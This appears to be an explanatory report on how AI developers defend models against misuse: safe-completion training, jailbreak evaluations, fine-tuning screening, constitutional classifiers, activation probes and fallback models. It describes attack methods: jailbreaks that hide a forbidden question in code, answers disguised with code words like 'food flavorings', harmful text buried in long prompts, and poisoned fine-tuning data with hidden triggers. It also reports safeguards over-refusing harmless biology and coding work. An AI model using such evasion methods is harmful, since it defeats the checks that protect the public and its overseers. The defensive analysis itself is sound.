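OpenAI changed this with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its new method, safe-completion training, judges mainly what the answer contains. One grader scores the answer's safety, *s*, from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, *h*, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

*r* = *h* × *s*

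An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Four possible answers to the pyrotechnics question might compare as follows, using invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness (*h*) | Safety (*s*) | Reward (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| General advice plus one borderline detail | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
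| One-sentence refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Full specifications earn no reward, however useful they are, because their usefulness is multiplied by a safety score of zero. The one-sentence refusal is safe but earns little because it gives little help. The model earns the most by helping as much as it can without breaking the policy.

GPT-5's actual answer to the technically worded question was close to the third row. It declined to give currents, batteries or wire lengths, and referred the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified firing systems. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed fireworks technician would have got more help from o3. Safe completion can therefore be stricter than refusal training, as it was on this question.

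The method also needed a new policy. Under OpenAI's earlier rules, the model was to refuse requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such requests. The new rules prohibit answers that would make harmful action meaningfully easier. For example, the model may describe commonly known methods of car theft in broad terms, but may not give a working procedure. A user's stated intent still matters. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

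Other developers have taken a similar approach. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic already preferred answers that were both more helpful and within policy when it trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair had the same design and training except for the safety method, so the researchers could attribute any difference in the answers to that method. The second pair, the products o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in general ability and many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1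 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's lead over o3 was larger. It gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

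GPT-5's large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts shows that it learned the new style of refusal, not that it gave criminals more of what they wanted. On the helpfulness scale, a bare refusal received the lowest score, 1, an answer with safety advice received a 2, and one with suitable alternatives received a 3, so a model trained to offer advice and alternatives was bound to do better. The gain is weak evidence about whether users found those refusals useful.

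As a partial check, OpenAI showed human reviewers pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without revealing its policy or which model had written which answer. For the controlled pair of models, reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, with the rest tied.

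OpenAI used another automated grader to rate how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, it rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the new method made answers to the same prompts more helpful but no safer, so much of GPT-5's advantage in biology may have come from its greater ability or from other changes in training.

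The controlled experiment is good evidence that a model can answer sensitive questions more fully without becoming less safe. But the study graded answers one at a time. A user could combine several permitted answers into something the policy would forbid, and rewarding each answer separately does not address that.

### Astra's refusals and what the test measured

OpenAI still uses safe completions, and by late 2026 it was working harder to make trained behaviour resist jailbreaks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak evaluations (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% (53.9% to 64.1%) for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

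The test used a fixed set of prompts written by other AI models, which OpenAI had instructed to get past the defences of earlier GPT models. OpenAI had used some of these attacker models to produce Astra's training data, so it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the others' style. It also switched off the classifiers and other safeguards outside the model, so the score reflects Astra's own behaviour.

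The test exaggerates how often older models such as Sol would fail in ordinary use, because the attackers had targeted those models. Sol refused only 5.8% of prompts in the "high risk" biology category, while Astra refused 97.3%. But on a separate set of severe biology requests, drawn partly from real traffic and red-teaming, Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time. Astra may still have weaknesses that attackers have not had time to find.

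A score on a fixed set of prompts is also a poor measure of how well a model resists someone who keeps trying. If every new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how a determined attacker can still succeed against a model with a high refusal rate. OpenAI therefore ran a second test in which attackers could read Astra's answers and adapt over several turns. Astra passed at a given number of attempts only if it resisted all of them. It did better than earlier models on this test too.

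Refusal figures mean little without knowing how often a model also refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. OpenAI reports that Astra is generally less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but it did slightly worse than Sol in biology, where it handled 97.8% of harmless requests without refusing, compared with Sol's 98.9%. The company also warns that some of the jailbreak scores of GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model, may be high because the model refuses more requests of every kind.

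An outside group, SecureBio, found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures reflect the safeguards as well as the model's own training, so they cannot confirm the 91.5%.

### A stricter boundary for some accounts

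OpenAI trained Astra to work with more than one refusal boundary. Astra helps with many dual-use cybersecurity tasks under the standard boundary. OpenAI can switch on a stricter one for accounts it assesses as higher risk, and Astra then refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do. Astra has a similar stricter setting for biology.

An account's history partly makes up for how little OpenAI can tell from the wording of a single request. OpenAI can restrict an account with a history of suspicious requests without refusing everyone else who asks the same thing. But it can also restrict honest customers by mistake, since a security tester's normal work can resemble an attacker's. OpenAI said before the launch that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

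### When customers retrain the model

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A developer might upload a few hundred past replies from its customer service team so that the model learns to write in the same style. When a provider offers this through an API, it trains the customised version on its own computers, and the developer never receives the parameters. But the developer chooses the examples, which gives it some influence over the model's behaviour.

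Further training can weaken a model's refusals, because post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. In January 2024, a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that training a model of the time on a handful of harmful examples, at a cost of well under a dollar, made it more willing to help with many kinds of harmful request that the examples had not covered. The training appeared to have weakened refusal in general. Developers can also weaken safeguards by accident, since harmless training data sometimes has the same effect.

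Providers check for this before and after training. On Azure, Microsoft automatically screens the uploaded examples. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a list of the categories involved. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI also tests the finished model, in 13 categories such as hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that each category has a pass threshold and that OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail. None of the 13 categories is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, although the one for illegal acts could cover both.

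These checks are likely to catch openly harmful uploads and many accidental failures. They are weaker against someone who prepares the data to evade them. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a training set can look entirely innocent, and that the resulting model can behave normally in tests and dangerously only under conditions the attacker has chosen. A provider that inspects examples one by one may therefore find nothing wrong.

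Stricter screening would stop more legitimate jobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reports that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged hardly anything in a training file, but the fine-tuning service rejected the file as unsafe. The developer had no way to tell whether the rejection was a false positive or the service had caught something that the public tool missed.

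OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and active customers can create new jobs only until 6 January 2027. The notice gives no reason. The models that customers can still adapt with their own example answers belong to the older GPT-4.1 family, so nobody can use the platform to train away Astra's refusals. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

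## Classifiers that check requests and answers

Some customers will get past a model's training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Providers therefore add classifiers that check the request, the answer or both. After a new attack, providers can retrain the classifiers without changing the model. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocked one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the known technique, and a new one may get past the classifier more often.

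### Tools for developers and checks they cannot remove

Developers can run some classifiers themselves. With OpenAI's free moderation filter, the developer decides which messages to check and whether to block a flagged message, show it to an employee or ignore the warning. Developers who would rather not send messages to another company can run an open-weight classifier. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one that checks requests in many languages. Its makers wrote rules for the harmful behaviour it should block and the legitimate contexts it should allow, such as journalism, support for victims and defensive security work.

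The provider runs other classifiers on all traffic to a model, and ordinary developers can't switch them off. These usually cover a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons, where a developer's own filter might be poorly made or missing. Providers keep some of the details secret because attackers could use them.

### From a written rule to a stopped answer

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds a classifier from a set of written rules, which the company calls a constitution. The constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and with scaling up their production. It also lists what the classifier must allow, including explanations of high-school chemistry and of the properties of household chemicals, because the classifier would otherwise block far more harmless chemistry.

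Anthropic then has a language model write thousands of examples of harmful and harmless requests and answers. This model has not been trained to refuse, so it will produce the harmful ones. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add many ordinary harmless requests, which they collected from contractors rather than customers.

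They use all this to fine-tune two language models. The input classifier checks the request before the main model starts to answer. The output classifier has a harder task because providers usually stream answers, sending each piece to the user as soon as the model has written it. Waiting for the full text would delay the answer, so the classifier produces a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful.

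A score leads to action only when it passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers, discarded those that flagged too many harmless requests, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks. One of their limits allowed 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard flags or blocks) on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot sessions. The provider chooses such limits and can change them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% in August.

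If the request scores above the threshold, the system refuses before the main model writes anything. If the answer's score crosses the threshold partway through, the system stops the stream. For example, with a hypothetical threshold of 0.8, an answer might begin with a definition, scoring 0.02, and move on to laboratory safety, scoring 0.10. It then starts to describe how to purify a restricted chemical, and the score rises to 0.55 and then 0.86, at which point the system stops it. The user keeps the definition and the safety advice but does not get the procedure. A provider can also use fallback, which means sending the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

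One high score is enough to end the answer, and the system can't take the decision back. Anthropic adjusted the training to reflect this. The prediction that the classifier learns from is a mixture:

*p* = (1 − *ω*) × current score + *ω* × highest score so far

At the start of training, *ω* is 0, so every token contributes and the classifier learns steadily. *ω* rises to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete, and from then on only the highest score counts, as it will when the classifier is in use.

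The classifier also depends on the software around it. During Anthropic's tests, a bug let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's report looked like a complete success until the researchers found the bug.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues reported results from two systems, and the better-known figures are easy to combine wrongly. Anthropic first built a strict prototype and invited 405 people to red-team it, which means trying, with permission, to defeat a system's safeguards in order to find their weaknesses. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a class of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks worried the company most because making a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who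 gets reliable answers to only a few of them is still stuck.

The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten in even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The most successful testers mostly reworded questions to sound innocent, or drew out very long answers that happened to contain points on the grading list. Sharma and colleagues think many of those answers were less useful than their grades suggest.

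But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. The researchers then built a practical version for chemical weapons, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They tested it on kinds of automated jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The refusal figure is rough because it comes from about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more for people asking about chemistry.

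People had spent thousands of hours attacking a system that was too strict to use, but the usable one had faced only automated tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) later had people attack a pair of input and output classifiers with thresholds suited to real customers, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. In 695,000 attempts, the testers found 13 such attacks. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

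### Judging the request and the answer together

Many of the successful attacks worked because neither classifier checked the whole conversation. In a reconstruction attack, the customer hides pieces of a forbidden question in something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. The input classifier reads the code but not the reassembled question. In an obfuscation attack, the customer has the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looks like a recipe to a classifier that reads nothing else.

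Disguises of this kind make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions, but 32.3% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it under one attack and 49% under another. The large gap between the two attacks suggests, though, that a patient attacker could find a disguise that reduces capability even less.

Anthropic addressed this problem with the exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request that produced it. It checks the request on its own first, then rereads the growing answer in batches as the main model writes. Seeing the request makes it much easier to recognise "food flavorings" as a code word. Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. However, checking each answer now required a larger model, and the new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the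 pair it replaced.

### A cheap check on everything

Most requests are plainly harmless, so running a compute-intensive check on all of them is wasteful. Anthropic therefore arranged its classifiers in a cascade, where one that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The first classifier can be oversensitive because its flags only trigger another check.

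The first cascade used two language models. The smaller model screened every exchange, at about a third of the larger model's cost per check, and the larger model checked only about 10% of exchanges. Screening therefore made up about 77% of the total cost, so Anthropic looked for a cheaper way to do it.

It chose a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations instead of its text. As a language model processes each token, every one of its layers computes a long list of numbers. These are the activations, and the model normally discards them once it has used them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

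*z* = **w** · **x** + *b*

Here **x** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. *z* is a logit, a score that equals 0 when the estimated chance of harm is 50% and rises as that chance increases. The probe adds little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small language model used as a classifier needs about 8 billion.

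In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

Anthropic had to correct two kinds of mistake that a simple probe makes. First, a single alarming word can briefly raise the score, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training and used a running average afterwards. Second, each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins with an ordinary question. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give high scores to the ordinary question too, so the researchers gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. A probe that used both corrections and read every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of the jailbreaks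 in a collection from earlier red-teaming, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did.

In the production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe reads every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines their scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

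Suppose the probe gives a suspicious exchange a score of 2, or an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier reads the text and gives it −3, or about 5%. The final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the final threshold, which Anthropic has not published.

Combining the probe with the text classifier works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. On the red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores matched the text classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' scores matched each other.

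OpenAI also uses two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that its quick first stage checks the topic of the content. For GPT-5, that stage determined whether the content was about biology. A biology student's homework would therefore go on to the slower check, while Anthropic's probe should let most of it through.

### How much the cascade saves

In trials on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier. The stronger classifier therefore ran about 18 times less often than if it had checked every exchange.

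The whole system cost about 40 times less to run than the exchange classifier on its own. Most of the saving came from the cascade, and much of the rest came from the updated second-stage classifier, which was about three times cheaper to run. Combining the cascade's 18-fold saving with the classifier's threefold saving would give a 54-fold saving. The measured saving was smaller, perhaps because suspicious conversations are longer than average. Anthropic puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

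The system flagged 0.05% of the traffic for refusal. The final decision cleared 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe had marked as suspicious. A probe with so many false alarms would block too many harmless exchanges if it could refuse requests by itself.

### What the attackers found

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs with paid human attackers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
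|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a way to make the production system answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover.

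The probe clearly made the system about eight times cheaper than the previous cascade, but the improvement in security is less certain because the counts of vulnerabilities are so small. At the rate of the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and at the rate of the cascade without a probe, about two. Finding one instead of two could easily be luck, and Anthropic had also changed the payments and half of the questions between the earlier and later tests. The figures do support the conclusion that the probe did not make the system noticeably easier to break.

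The attackers who answer a public bounty are also not the world's best. Expert red-teamers outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, a weakness the bounty results had not revealed.

Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% reduction in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop, because the older design refused only 0.073% of real traffic when Cunningham and colleagues ran it. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The new system is better described as keeping refusals very low with a tiny fraction of the computation used before.

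### Google's probes and very long requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind has used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only while the model reads the request. Anthropic's probe also runs during the answer, so it can still catch a request whose purpose wasn't clear at the start.

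Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in a prompt that long. A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and the other 899,900 score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. In Google's tests, the averaging probe missed 99.13% of attacks hidden in long prompts.

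To solve this, the researchers slid a window of ten tokens along the prompt, calculated a weighted average inside each window, and kept the highest result. A window that falls inside the harmful passage now scores 10, however much harmless text surrounds it. Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer prompts, which have more places for one to occur. One design that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The windowed probe flagged 1.23% of them and missed 3.03% of the long attacks, although Google had trained it only on short prompts. Training another design directly on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

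The error rates vary widely by type of request. The last column gives the results when Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to judge the text.

| Type of request | Windowed probe | Averaging probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate short security questions | 6.71% | 11.41% | 14.09% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.23% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
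| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.58% | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Attacks hidden in very long requests | 3.03% | 99.13% | 6.06% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 26.25% | 63.32% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.41% | 70.48% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by another model | 42.46% | 47.56% | 20.65% |

Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker can disguise words more easily than a model's internal activity. Google's results only partly support this. The windowed probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but it missed about twice as many attacks rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting.

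Google also tried a cascade in which the probe clears requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error are wide. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

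Google's false alarm rate of 0.7% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because Google's figure is for a probe alone, while Anthropic's is for a full system in which a stronger classifier has cleared most of what the probe flagged. Hacking is also harder to police than nerve agents, because so many of the requests are dual-use. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

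### Following an agent through a long session

A model working as an agent may run commands for hours, and harmful steps can come between harmless ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for such sessions at Reflection AI, an American developer. The probe keeps a small running memory, so its score for each token depends on what happened earlier. The researchers labelled each request, action or explanation separately rather than labelling whole conversations. A probe trained this way can raise an alarm at a harmful request and clear it if the model refuses.

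They set the probe to flag at most 5% of a deliberately difficult set of harmless sessions. It then detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text with the policy in its prompt. Probes take less compute than language models, but this result contradicts the usual assumption that they are also less accurate. However, the comparison somewhat favoured the probe, which had learned from over a million labelled passages about hacking, while Kimi K3 had no special training. A language model also wrote the labels, so the probe's score measures agreement with that model's judgements.

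The probe lost its advantage on short, isolated requests. When false alarms had to stay low, Kimi K3 and two other language models were better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, much lower than the 5% setting might suggest.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had beaten their model's own defences. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but at least one attack still went unnoticed for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so a real attacker could probably do better.

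Even a probe slows responses if the system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 people using the model at once, this raised the median delay before the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds and reduced total output by 4.8%. Giving the probe its own graphics processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6% but added the expense of another processor.

### A nuclear classifier that neither side could test alone

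A private company cannot easily write rules about nuclear weapons, because the facts it would need are secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude, then wrote a list of signs that distinguish weapons work from nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's level of secrecy allowed them to share it with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

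The NNSA couldn't share classified material and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

If all the errors were missed threats, these three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning (3.8% ÷ 5.2%), whereas almost nobody in real traffic is trying to build a nuclear weapon. The test also had too few harmless prompts for the absence of false alarms to prove much. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 of them without a mistake.

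The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. A later step that summarised several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is good evidence that the classifier works on real conversations, but it doesn't establish its detection rate.

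### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. In an invented example, a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate is close to the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refused.

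- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.0005 ≈ 5,000
- Share of alarms that are right: 95 ÷ 5,095 ≈ 2%

Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only about 2% of its alarms would still be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would raise that share to about 16%, with 95 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be correct depends on how the provider responds to them. If it only blocks the answer, it interrupts about one harmless exchange in 2,000 and stops 95 of the 100 harmful ones. Many companies would accept that to keep their models from helping with a biological weapon. If the provider closed a customer's account after one alarm, about 98% of the closures would be mistakes.

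Having people check every alarm would be expensive. At five minutes each, 5,095 alarms would take about 425 hours a day, the full working day of 53 employees. A cheaper method is to look at how alarms cluster over time, since a customer who sets off the classifier in session after session is much more likely to mean harm than one who does so once.

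## Safety margins and the cost of false alarms

A provider can cut false alarms by raising the score at which its classifier acts, but more harmful requests then get through. For its most capable models, Anthropic instead blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this band of requests the safety margin.

### Four kinds of request and one threshold

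Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the margin with a diagram that ranks cybersecurity requests from harmless to harmful. The examples below come from Anthropic's longer list of what its classifiers should allow and block.

| Kind of request | Example | With a narrow margin | With a wide margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Debugging a program | Allowed | Allowed, with occasional mistakes |
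| Probably harmless | Finding a flaw that other tools can already find | Mostly allowed | Often blocked |
| Dual-use | Writing an exploit for an authorised test | Mostly blocked | Almost always blocked |
| Clearly harmful | Writing ransomware | Blocked, with some misses | Blocked, with fewer misses |

The margin is useful because a classifier's scores are imprecise. In a hypothetical example, a debugging question scores 0.05, a request to scan for known flaws scores 0.35, and a request for ransomware scores 0.95. An attacker then describes the ransomware as a backup tool that encrypts files, and the score drops to 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would let this request through, while a threshold of 0.3 would block it but also block the scan.

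A wide margin also makes weak jailbreaks less useful. A trick that lowers a request's score slightly may only get the attacker answers to requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. But the margin doesn't stop a request disguised so well that it scores like ordinary debugging.

Providers can reduce false alarms in three ways. They can raise the threshold for blocking a request, which lets more harmful requests through. They can train a better classifier, which may avoid this problem. Or they can decide that some of the dual-use work they were blocking is acceptable. An announced drop in false alarms may come from any mixture of the three.

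### Refusal, fallback and added instructions

The simplest response to a flag is to refuse. When Anthropic's API blocks a request, it returns its normal success code rather than an error, and gives "refusal" as the reason the answer stopped, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio" (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). A developer whose software checks only for error codes could mistake an empty or half-finished answer for a complete one.

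Under fallback, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's own apps do this by default and show the user which model replied. API customers must request it in every call because no setting covers a whole account. If the classifier stops the first model partway through an answer, the customer keeps the text written so far and the second model continues from there, with a marker at the switch. Later turns in the conversation go straight to the second model with no new marker, so the customer has to check the usage record to know which model wrote them.

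The provider can also keep the original model and change its instructions, for example by adding a line to the prompt that tells the model to give only general advice. The answer looks ordinary, so the customer can't tell that the instructions have changed unless the provider discloses it.

Falling back to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software developer paddo (2026), points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Claude Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. These attacks matter less if the fallback model can do little damage, which is the reason for switching to it.

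### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for vetted users. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

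The blocks were broadest in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions about weapons, but the company was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups doing risky research, and its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Doctors use this harmless virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore had Fable 5 fall back for most biology and chemistry requests, knowing that many were innocent.

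Customers could also set off a classifier without typing anything suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including web pages, uploaded files and stored memories. A harmless question about a long report can fail the checks because of one paragraph in the report.

False alarms increased in July. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 for almost three weeks after a report of a jailbreak, then brought it back with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Some users thought the company had made the model itself worse. According to paddo, an outside tester found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

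### Near-total blocking behind a low average

The 5% figure is an average over all sessions. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions concern biology and all 40 fall back, the overall rate is only 4%, but every biologist is blocked every time.

Independent tests found something similar. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI calculated its scores twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and then with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable 5's score on the company's overall index, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on the science test GPQA Diamond, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

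The two GPQA scores differ by 37.62 percentage points, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher one. Neither score measures Fable 5's ability to answer science questions. API customers can expect the lower score unless they have set up fallback, in which case they can expect something like the higher one.

Other testers recorded rates between these extremes. Artificial Analysis saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of switching models. These exams contain far more science than everyday traffic, so their high rates are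 compatible with Anthropic's 5%. The exam results are still the better guide for a laboratory choosing a model.

### The August rewrite of the biology rules

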